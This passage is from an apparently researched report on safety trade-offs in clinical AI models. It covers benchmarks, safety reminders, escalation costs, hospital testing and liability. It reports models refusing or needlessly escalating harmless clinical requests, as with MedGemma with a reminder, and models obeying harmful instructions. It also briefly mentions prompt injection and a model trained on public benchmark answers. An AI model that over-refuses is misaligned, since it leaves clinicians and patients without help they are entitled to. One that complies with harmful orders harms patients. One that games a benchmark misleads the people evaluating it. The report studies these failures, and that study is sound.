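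Outright refusals of ordinary medical questions seem rare. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions to four commercial models in nine languages and counted the answers that declined and offered nothing useful. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 0.44%, mostly from questions in Swahili and Zulu, and none of the four refused a question in English. But these questions came without a patient's record, and a model that answers questions freely may still refuse to carry out a task. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that harmful text in retrieved documents can make a model refuse a harmless question. A chart that describes an overdose could conceivably make a model refuse to write a discharge summary.

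Needless escalation is harder to count because people disagree about which escalations are needless. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an AI agent that sorts readings from remotely monitored patients by urgency. In 105 cases it rated the urgency higher than the human raters did. When two physicians reviewed the 17 most severe disagreements, they agreed with the agent in 15 or 16. Its ratings reflected, for example, that a low oxygen level is more worrying in a patient already receiving extra oxygen. The smaller disagreements, which the physicians did not review, may include more false alarms.

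Some people in medicine would accept a lot of over-refusal. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, which announced the drug-name experiment by Chen and colleagues, includes a call to put far more weight on harmlessness, even if that makes models less helpful. That is reasonable when the request is for a letter full of false claims, because refusing harms nobody. It works less well when a patient needs the answer. A physician wrote the cases in *IatroBench* (2026) so that refusing leaves a specific danger in place. In one, a layperson needs a schedule for coming off a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, and seeing a doctor, the usual advice, is not an option. Stopping such a drug abruptly can cause seizures, so refusing to give a schedule is not the safe choice.

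### A hospital robot and 270 pairs of instructions

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, measured both kinds of failure in 72 models and also tested a reminder. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and equipment including a life-support machine. The system prompt listed 11 things the robot could do, such as going to an object, picking it up, switching a machine on or off, and changing electronic data. Given an instruction, the model had to either write commands for the robot or refuse.

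The 270 harmful instructions covered nine categories, including ignoring an emergency alarm, giving a patient someone else's medication and stealing controlled drugs. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one as a harmless instruction with much the same sentence structure and setting. It could not just insert "do not", so an order to push a patient out of bed might become an order to go to the bed and summarize the patient's condition. This pairing makes it hard for a model to do well by reacting to words like "medication cart" or "life support". GPT-5.4 also graded the responses, recording a violation if a response broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics and an over-refusal if the model explicitly refused a harmless instruction.

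On average, the models committed violations on 54.4% of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. Individual violation rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Of the 72 models, 44 refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, and only Llama 3.2 3B, at 57.0%, refused more than half. The median violation rate was 23.7% for commercial models and 72.8% for open-weight models, the kind Mount Sinai tested. Extra medical training did not reliably help. Of the 14 models that had it, seven did better than the general-purpose models they came from.

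The 11.9% over-refusal rate excludes most needless escalation. On the five-point scale for harmless instructions, asking for unnecessary human confirmation scored 3, and only a score of 4 or 5 counted as over-refusal. A model that checked with the nurse before following every harmless instruction could have had an over-refusal rate of zero. Since Mount Sinai's reminders encouraged models to verify or escalate, any excess caution they caused would probably fall largely in this uncounted category.

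Models resisted orders to steal or destroy better than orders that sound like ordinary work. One of these ordinary-sounding orders was to turn up the oxygen on a life-support machine immediately. A doctor might have a good reason to give that order, so a model that is more cautious about such orders will also delay some legitimate ones.

### What the reminder did to the least safe models

Nakao and Takemoto tested the self-reminder, a general instruction to behave responsibly, on the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. The average rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. That drop is nearly as large in percentage points as the one in the Mount Sinai study, but it eliminated only 6% of the violations. Fifteen models improved and two got slightly worse, and the lowest rate was still 71.9%. They attribute the small effect to the fact that a reminder relies on what the model has already learned about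 what is unsafe, which is little in weakly trained models.

With the safety reminder, over-refusal rose in nine of the 17 models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one, with no statistically significant change overall. But in MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, it rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, or from 19 to 260 of the 270 harmless instructions. The significance test ranks changes by size, so this 89-point jump counts only as the largest of the 17, no matter how large it is. A hospital that read only the overall result would conclude that the reminder does no harm, and might add it to a model that would then refuse nearly every safe request.

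With the reminder, MedGemma refused nearly every harmless instruction but still mishandled most of the harmful ones. All 17 models had violation rates of at least 71.9%. The grading may partly explain this combination, because it relied on a single model and the researchers checked only 45 responses to harmful instructions. But other medical tests have also found both failures together. *CARES*, cited in a 2026 paper on cancer treatment reviews (*OpenMTB-Audit*), showed that models may obey harmful medical requests and also refuse safe ones.

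Caution can also mean ordering extra tests, again without making patients safer. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which has models order tests and decide whether to treat or refer patients, Qwen2.5 72B had the highest diagnostic costs, at $473, and a worse safety record than Kimi K2.6, which spent $34 and referred patients quickly.

### Why the trade-off shows up only within families

Across the 72 models, safer models did not generally refuse harmless instructions more often. The rank correlation between violation rate and over-refusal rate was −0.099, indistinguishable from zero. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with fewer violations always refused harmless instructions more often. Within the Claude family, however, the correlation was −0.893, and within Gemini it was −0.821. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%, both well above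 the average for all models.

The two findings are compatible if models differ in judgment as well as in caution. The table shows figures for four invented models, calculated with the *d*′ measure from Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts. Two models have weak judgment (a *d*′ of 1) and two have good judgment (a *d*′ of 3).

| Invented model | Harmful instructions obeyed | Harmless instructions refused |
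|---|---|---|
| Weak judgment, less cautious | 50% | 16% |
| Weak judgment, more cautious | 31% | 31% |
| Good judgment, less cautious | 7% | 7% |
| Good judgment, more cautious | 2% | 16% |

Within each pair of models from the same developer, the more cautious model obeys fewer harmful instructions but refuses more harmless ones. This is probably because models from one developer have similar judgment and differ mainly in caution. The pattern disappears across all four models because those with good judgment obey fewer harmful instructions without refusing more harmless ones.

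The evidence for the trade-off is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each family had only seven models, and Nakao and Takemoto looked at the families separately after noticing that particular models had high refusal rates. If the explanation is right, though, we can learn little about reminders from the reassuring result for all 72 models. A hospital that adds a reminder keeps the same model, so the reminder may well make the model more cautious without improving its judgment.

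### Valid requests after retraining

Training a model to refuse illogical requests may also make it refuse sensible ones. Chen and colleagues trained two models on examples of refusing requests for illogical letters about drugs, then wrote 20 sensible requests to check whether the models would still comply. Ten were based on real drug safety recalls, five on real government announcements and five on invented reasons for canceling an event. GPT-4o-mini carried out 15 and Llama 3 8B carried out 12, and both refused more often than they had before the training.

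*When Helpfulness Backfires* concludes that the training did not cause over-rejection, because the models mostly complied and always explained that a request might be unrealistic. This seems too generous. The recalls were real, so refusing because they sounded unrealistic is over-refusal even when the model explains why. GPT-4o-mini refused five of 20 valid requests and Llama 3 8B refused eight, which would be a serious defect in a tool for drafting safety notices. With so few cases, the true rates are very uncertain, somewhere between 9% and 49% for GPT-4o-mini and between 19% and 64% for Llama 3 8B.

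The training set may explain the result. All 300 examples showed illogical requests, so refusing everything would have fitted them quite well. Scores on ten standard tests barely changed after the training, but those tests mostly measure a model's knowledge, which can stay the same even if the model refuses more requests. Chen and colleagues designed the check for the retrained models, so it does not show whether their written hints, which were very effective with GPT-4o, also block valid requests.

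### Reminders that ask for escalation

In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that more closely resembles Mount Sinai's reminders. They wrote 400 short clinical episodes, such as a patient's message about a surgical wound, and gave five small open-weight models four possible actions: answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. Each model worked once with a plain prompt and once with a longer one, which had instructions to check for warning signs and for missing, outdated and conflicting information. The longer prompt also included a statement that a missed escalation does more harm than an unnecessary one. Of the 320 episodes used for the results, 100 called for escalation and 220 did not. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

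| Model | Needed escalations made, plain prompt | Needed escalations made, longer prompt | Needless escalations, plain prompt | Needless escalations, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46 | 54 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52 | 68 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64 | 52 | 4 | 3 |

With the longer prompt, Qwen3.5-9B made 16 more needed escalations and three more needless ones. Its *d*′ fell slightly, from about 2.7 to 2.6, so greater caution can account for the whole gain without any improvement in judgment. The added caution led to few needless escalations because the model had hardly ever made them before. Gemma, by contrast, missed 12 more dangerous cases with the longer prompt. It also chose an acceptable action in only 53% of the episodes with complete and clear information. It tended to ask for clarification, and unnecessary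 questions take up a clinician's time even though they don't count as escalations.

The researchers then added a program that scanned each episode for signs of danger or contradiction and could override the model. With it, Qwen3.5-9B made 76 of the needed escalations, eight more than before, and 16 needless ones, 12 more than before. The program therefore added 1.5 needless escalations for each additional needed one. But nearly a third of the test episodes called for escalation. If only 2% of requests did, the program would add about 33 needless escalations for each additional needed one. The episodes were invented, and a single author decided which ones needed a clinician, so the exact counts matter less than how this ratio changes with how common danger is. The program also failed to recognize any of 30 warning phrases once the researchers reworded them.

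### A thousand requests

The same arithmetic applies to a reminder. Suppose clinicians send a model 1,000 requests, 20 (2%) of them unsafe, and a reminder cuts potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% of the unsafe requests, as it did on average in the Mount Sinai study. Suppose also that the reminder raises needless escalation by three percentage points, and that a clinician spends three minutes reading and answering each message. The three points and the three minutes are illustrative, not measured.

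The reminder then prevents 20 × 0.065 = 1.3 potentially harmful choices and adds 980 × 0.03 ≈ 29 needless escalations, which take about 88 minutes. In general,

needless escalations per harmful choice prevented = (1 − *u*) *n* / (*u* *a*)

where *u* is the share of requests that are unsafe, *n* is the rise in needless escalation and *a* is the fall in potentially harmful choices. With these figures the ratio is about 23, or 68 minutes of clinicians' time for each harmful choice prevented. The result depends heavily on *u*.

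| Unsafe requests per 1,000 | Harmful choices prevented | Needless escalations added | Clinician time per harmful choice prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 30 | 11.5 hours |
| 20 | 1.3 | 29 | 68 minutes |
| 100 | 6.5 | 27 | 12 minutes |

Whether preventing one harmful choice is worth 68 minutes depends on the harm. That is very little time to prevent a dangerous heart rhythm in the patient on spironolactone, but rather a lot to prevent one unnecessary CT scan. If physicians would have caught nine out of ten harmful choices anyway, the time rises to more than 11 hours for each one that only the reminder stops.

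Zheng, Yao and colleagues used a score that adds one point for each correct decision, subtracts one for each needless escalation and subtracts five for each missed one. Catching an unsafe request that would have been missed gains six points and needlessly escalating a safe one loses two, so one catch offsets three needless escalations. The reminder in this example causes 23 needless escalations for each catch, so it would lower the score. It would raise the score only if more than about 13% of requests were unsafe. Zheng, Yao and colleagues say their weights do not estimate clinical harm or staffing costs, and a hospital worried about fatal errors could justify a penalty much larger than five for a miss. On these assumptions, a reminder makes more sense in a tool that drafts medication plans than in one that mostly summarizes notes.

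### When clinicians stop reading the warnings

Experience with older software suggests that clinicians read the thousandth message less carefully than the first, which the calculation doesn't account for. Prescribing systems have long shown alerts about allergies, doses and drug interactions. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of earlier studies, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of those decisions were sound, but in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues judged only about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate.

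Clinicians who see too many alerts pay less attention to each one, a problem called alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit.

In the example, the reminder's benefit would disappear if clinicians paid slightly less attention to escalations. Suppose the model already escalated 5% of safe requests before the reminder, and that every safe response to an unsafe request is an escalation. The reminder then raises the number of escalations from about 66 to about 96, but the number of justified ones only from 17 to 18, so the justified share falls from 25% to 19%. If clinicians acted on 90% of justified escalations before the reminder, it does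 more harm than good if they act on fewer than about 83% afterward.

A model's question may hold a physician's attention better than a pop-up because it can name the patient's last potassium result and the drug she started three days ago. The physician can judge a message like that in seconds, but will probably learn within a week to dismiss a generic warning such as "This request may conflict with patient safety."

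## Testing, human review and rules once a system is in use

The Mount Sinai researchers propose that hospitals run automated safety tests before using a model in clinical work and repeat them whenever the developer updates it. Published averages are a poor substitute because a reminder that barely affects one model can make another refuse nearly every harmless request. An update can also change how well a reminder works, as the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 showed.

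### A safety test in one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to test a tool that drafts follow-up plans. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. Clinicians choose 60 situations from the hospital's own work in which a plausible instruction could harm a patient, such as skipping a blood test after a new prescription or stopping an antibiotic early. They use deidentified charts and leave in the irrelevant detail.
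2. They write an unsafe and a safe version of each situation, with the same instruction in both. In one pair, the instruction is to leave out the repeat potassium test for the woman on spironolactone. In the unsafe version, nobody else has arranged a test. In the safe version, her chart shows that her kidney clinic will do one on the same day, so the instruction only avoids a duplicate. Two clinicians label every version independently, and a third settles disagreements.
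3. The team frames each instruction in four ways: plainly, as urgent, as a superior's order, and with a reason attached. The reason must not change the right answer. "We checked it yesterday" might, but "she hates needles" doesn't.
4. Software sends every prompt through the finished product, with the hospital's own system prompt, reminder, record search and temperature setting. It repeats each prompt five times, always in a new conversation. This makes 60 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 2,400 runs, half of them with unsafe instructions.
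5. A program checks whether each plan includes the necessary test or passes the question to a clinician. Clinicians read every answer that the program marks as harmful and a sample of the rest.
6. The hospital compares the results with limits that it set in advance. It might accept no plan that could cause severe harm, and allow the tool to block or needlessly escalate at most 3% of the safe instructions.

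The test should use the finished product because the same model can perform differently inside it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of clinical advice, tested some commercial products both by hand and through the automated connection that developers use. Scores were lower by hand in every case where the two methods could be compared, but the tests took place at different times, which may explain some of the gap.

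The researchers also tried adding a prompt that asked for complete recommendations. It improved the general-purpose models but worsened clinical products that search the medical literature, probably because the vendors had already tuned their own system prompts. A hospital that adds a safety reminder to a commercial product could run into the same problem.

The hospital should also hide some test cases from the people who adjust the reminder. If they rewrite the reminder until the tool passes, its wording may work only on those 60 situations. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. To simulate cheating, they gave one model the public answers in its prompt and trained another on them. Both models did almost perfectly on the public cases and much worse on the private ones.

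Like an update from the developer, a new system prompt or a change to the record search is a reason to repeat the test, because it changes what the model receives. If the old version had no failures and the new one has three in the same number of runs, the new version has exceeded a limit of zero failures, but it isn't necessarily worse. When two equally safe versions have three failures between them, all three will fall on the new one by chance one time in eight.

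### What a clean result proves

If a model makes no potentially harmful choice in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate may still be well above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
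| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A physician who tries ten unsafe instructions and gets ten safe answers can't rule out that the model fails on a quarter of such instructions. After 300 tests without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate drops to about 1%. If one task in a hundred contained an unsafe instruction, a 1% failure rate would still mean about eight potentially harmful choices a year at Duke's volume of 80,465 tasks.

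The calculation assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of one case are far from independent. In the Mount Sinai study, all ten identical runs gave the same kind of answer in 80.4% of groups. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results from the same underlying case. The hospital's test includes 1,200 runs with unsafe instructions, but they come from only 60 situations, with 20 runs each. After the correction for clustering used earlier, they are equivalent to about 114 independent runs at a correlation of 0.5 and 70 at 0.85. With no failures, the test would rule out only failure rates above 2.6% or 4.2%, respectively, whereas 1,200 independent runs would rule out rates above 0.25%.

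New situations would lower these limits far more than extra runs, but they cost more, because clinicians have to write and label them.

A limit of zero failures also has a drawback, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail a test of 300 independent runs about a quarter of the time. A hospital could allow one failure and still show a rate below 1%, but it would need roughly 475 runs. Whether it should allow one depends on the type of failure. It could tolerate an unnecessary scan, but not a missed potassium test in a patient with failing kidneys.

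The limit also applies only to instructions like those in the test. If the test included no request to restart a blood thinner after surgery, 3,000 runs without a failure are little evidence of how the model would handle one.

### Broader tests of clinical harm

A model that rejects every unsafe instruction can still give bad advice when it receives none. NOHARM measures this more common risk. Wu and colleagues took real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. They chose 100 cases from ten specialties and made ten variants of each by changing details that should not affect the advice. Including the originals, this produced 1,100 tasks.

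For each case, the team listed the actions a physician might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9 according to how far its benefits outweighed its harms. A model could fail by recommending a harmful action (an error of commission) or by leaving out a necessary one (an error of omission). An error counted as severe only if all three raters considered it severe. The models wrote free text, which other models matched to the list. These automated graders agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

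Among 20 recent models and four clinical search products, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. Every model did worse on variants of the cases, which is a good reason to test several versions of each case.

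These figures can't be compared directly with Mount Sinai's 16.6%, because NOHARM's questions are honest requests for help and its models write free-form answers. The two tests complement each other. Leaving out the potassium test, as instructed, would be an omission, and NOHARM's results suggest that models are prone to omissions even without being told to make them. Some of these omissions may be less serious than they sound, because many involved counseling or follow-up, and the graders often marked an action as missing when the model had only implied it.

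Another broad test, MedGuard, covers trustworthiness more than treatment. Its 1,000 multiple-choice questions are split evenly among ten topics, including confidentiality, misspelled records, everyday language and sycophancy. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample question containing something close to an unsafe system-prompt instruction. It tells the model to always recommend one company's drugs, then asks for the first step in caring for a man with worsening chest pain.

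UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports results for 16 models, published in October in the same journal as the Mount Sinai study. All the models did better on ordinary medical knowledge than on MedGuard. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and, on average, beat the four models chosen for comparison. The models did worst on racial equity, averaging 0.11 out of 1. To test this, the researchers changed only the patient's race or ethnicity and asked for a prediction of the risk of death or the cost of care. A model earned credit only if its prediction stayed the same in every version. The standard is strict, since a change from "low" to "very low" counts as a failure, but no model scored above 0.5.

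The researchers also added instructions that emphasized safe behavior, but the gains were limited and inconsistent. This result seems to conflict with Mount Sinai's because the two studies tested different behaviors. A model can follow a reminder to check with a clinician by choosing the option that does so, but no single option satisfies a reminder to treat patients of different races alike, because the model is given one version of the patient at a time, with no other version to compare. Reminders are probably most useful when the problem is evident in the prompt and the safe response is one obvious action.

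### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it, makes clinician review a weaker safeguard against harmful drafts than it sounds. Developers and hospitals usually cite this review when answering concerns about such drafts.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, and the other received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. The second group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the first, and the adjusted difference was 14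 percentage points. If the scores cover all six cases and the groups did equally well on the three with unaltered recommendations, each wrong recommendation lowered the score for its case by about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Explanations and experience don't solve the problem either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions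 were always right, so the radiologists had reason to trust the rest, as clinicians would with a good hospital tool.

Many clinical products now link their claims to sources so that physicians can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well this works. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, and then again after seeing a model's answer and its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases. In this small sample, physicians kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support it.

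The best opposing evidence comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases, with often poor advice from a predictive system (not a language model). Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. Many responded to bad advice by choosing a similar but better treatment. Even so, they chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was about the same for good and bad recommendations.

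Physicians who agree with a model's wrong answer may also have reached it on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians' first diagnosis matched the model's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 when the software hid it. The difference could be due to chance. A study without this comparison would have blamed the model for many errors that physicians would have made anyway.

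Results from working clinics are mixed too. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. Clinicians also sometimes fail to act on good warnings. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs in which a model had flagged something in the record as wrong or harmful. They rated 91.8% of these as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, and the experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of the encounters. Clinicians might also fail to act on a model's escalations.

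A rough calculation shows how much depends on physicians' review. Suppose physicians let through 35% of the potentially harmful choices, about the rate at which the physicians in Chanda's study gave up a right answer. Without a reminder, 16.6% of unsafe instructions would lead to a potentially harmful choice, and 5.8% would lead to one that gets past the physician. With a reminder, the 5.8% would fall to 3.5%. But if convincing citations raised the share that physicians let through to 65%, it would be 6.6% even with a reminder, higher than the 5.8% with no reminder and more careful review.

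None of these experiments tested the situation in the Mount Sinai study, where a person asks for the unsafe action. If the physician who reviews the plan also told the model to leave out the potassium test, the physician will see its absence as correct. Review should work better when the instruction came from an old note or a colleague's saved prompt, though the physician still has to notice that the test is missing. Hospitals could get more protection from a second reviewer who sees the chart and the plan but not the instruction. That reviewer could be another model. In NOHARM, plans scored 2.6 points higher on average when a model from a different company reviewed them than when the first model reviewed its own work.

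### When the model acts on its own

An agent can place an order, book an appointment or message a patient, so a mistake can take effect before anyone reads it. Suppose an agent arranges the follow-up for the patient on spironolactone by reading the chart, writing a plan, ordering the tests, booking the visit and filing a summary. If it leaves the potassium test out of the plan, it won't order the test either, and the next agent or physician to open the chart may read in the summary that follow-up is complete. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes more generally how a wrong judgment can become part of a chain in which the agent acts, evaluates the result and plans again.

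Small failure rates also add up over many steps. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of a harmful error at each of 20 steps, it will make at least one in 18% of its tasks. A reminder that cut the rate at each step by 39% would reduce this to about 11.5%. A test of 300 single answers can't rule out a 1% error rate even if it finds no errors, so an agent that passes could still make a harmful error in nearly one in five of these 20-step tasks. The figure could be lower, because most steps offer no chance to do harm and a later step may catch an earlier mistake. A hospital can measure it only by testing whole tasks and checking the resulting orders and messages, as well as what the agent writes about them.

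The prompt also grows as the agent works, since each search result, note and earlier action is added to it. A two-sentence reminder at the start may end up with thousands of words after it. The Mount Sinai study tested single multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't show whether the reminder would still work in that case. Repeating the reminder just before each order might help. Text that an agent retrieves may also contain hidden instructions meant to redirect it, an attack called prompt injection.

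Software limits are more dependable than a safety reminder. If the agent's account can't cancel a test or sign a prescription, no instruction can make it do so. A hospital can let an agent book visits freely but require a clinician's approval for anything hard to undo. American Medical Association delegates likewise adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not make decisions autonomously, and in October 2026 the association released a governance framework for agents, as Gleeson (2026) reports in *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*.

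### Who is responsible when a patient comes to harm

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which leaves out much of the AI in health care. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software from that definition if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
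- It makes recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. A tool that drafts a plan and links to its sources may well qualify. An agent that places orders by itself probably wouldn't, because no professional reviews a recommendation first. The last condition relies on physicians to catch mistakes when they can see the basis for advice, and the results from Chanda and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they will. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering a new framework for devices that use AI. The device makers' trade group wants the agency to keep its current approach, while hospitals generally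 want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform.

When a patient comes to harm, courts decide who pays, mostly under state law. The FDA's rules don't settle this. A physician who signs a harmful plan can face a malpractice claim whether or not a model drafted it. Contracts can protect the developer. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer was not liable because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. Medical Brief quotes Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, as saying that patients may also struggle to get information about how a product works or to prove that it caused the harm, and that the parties "may point to one another as the party at fault".

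The AMA wants to move more of this responsibility away from physicians. On October 29, 2026, it published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, which vendors can use to pass legal costs on to their customers. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and publish performance data, and it would hold hospitals, insurers or vendors responsible when they require physicians to use a product that causes harm. None of these proposals changes a physician's liability today.

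European Union law regulates more of this software. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, and most of it needs an independent assessment before sale. A hospital that builds such a tool for itself from an open-weight model takes on many of the manufacturer's duties. The AI Act adds requirements for risk management and human oversight, but these won't apply to medical devices until August 2027 at the earliest.

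A new EU directive on product liability covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from defects, including defects that arise from its own updates. If the technology is too complex for a patient to prove a defect, a court can presume one when the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer also can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured patient, so a license like the one in Alabama would protect it much less.

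None of these rules deals specifically with unsafe instructions, and responsibility will probably depend on who wrote the instruction. A physician who told the model to leave out the potassium test would have trouble blaming the product, and might not count as using it "as intended" under the AMA's proposal. If the instruction came from the hospital's system prompt, the physician may never have seen it, and the hospital would bear more of the responsibility. Hospitals therefore need to keep the full prompt behind each draft, including the system prompt and retrieved notes, and record the model version, because the finished plan doesn't show where the instruction came from.
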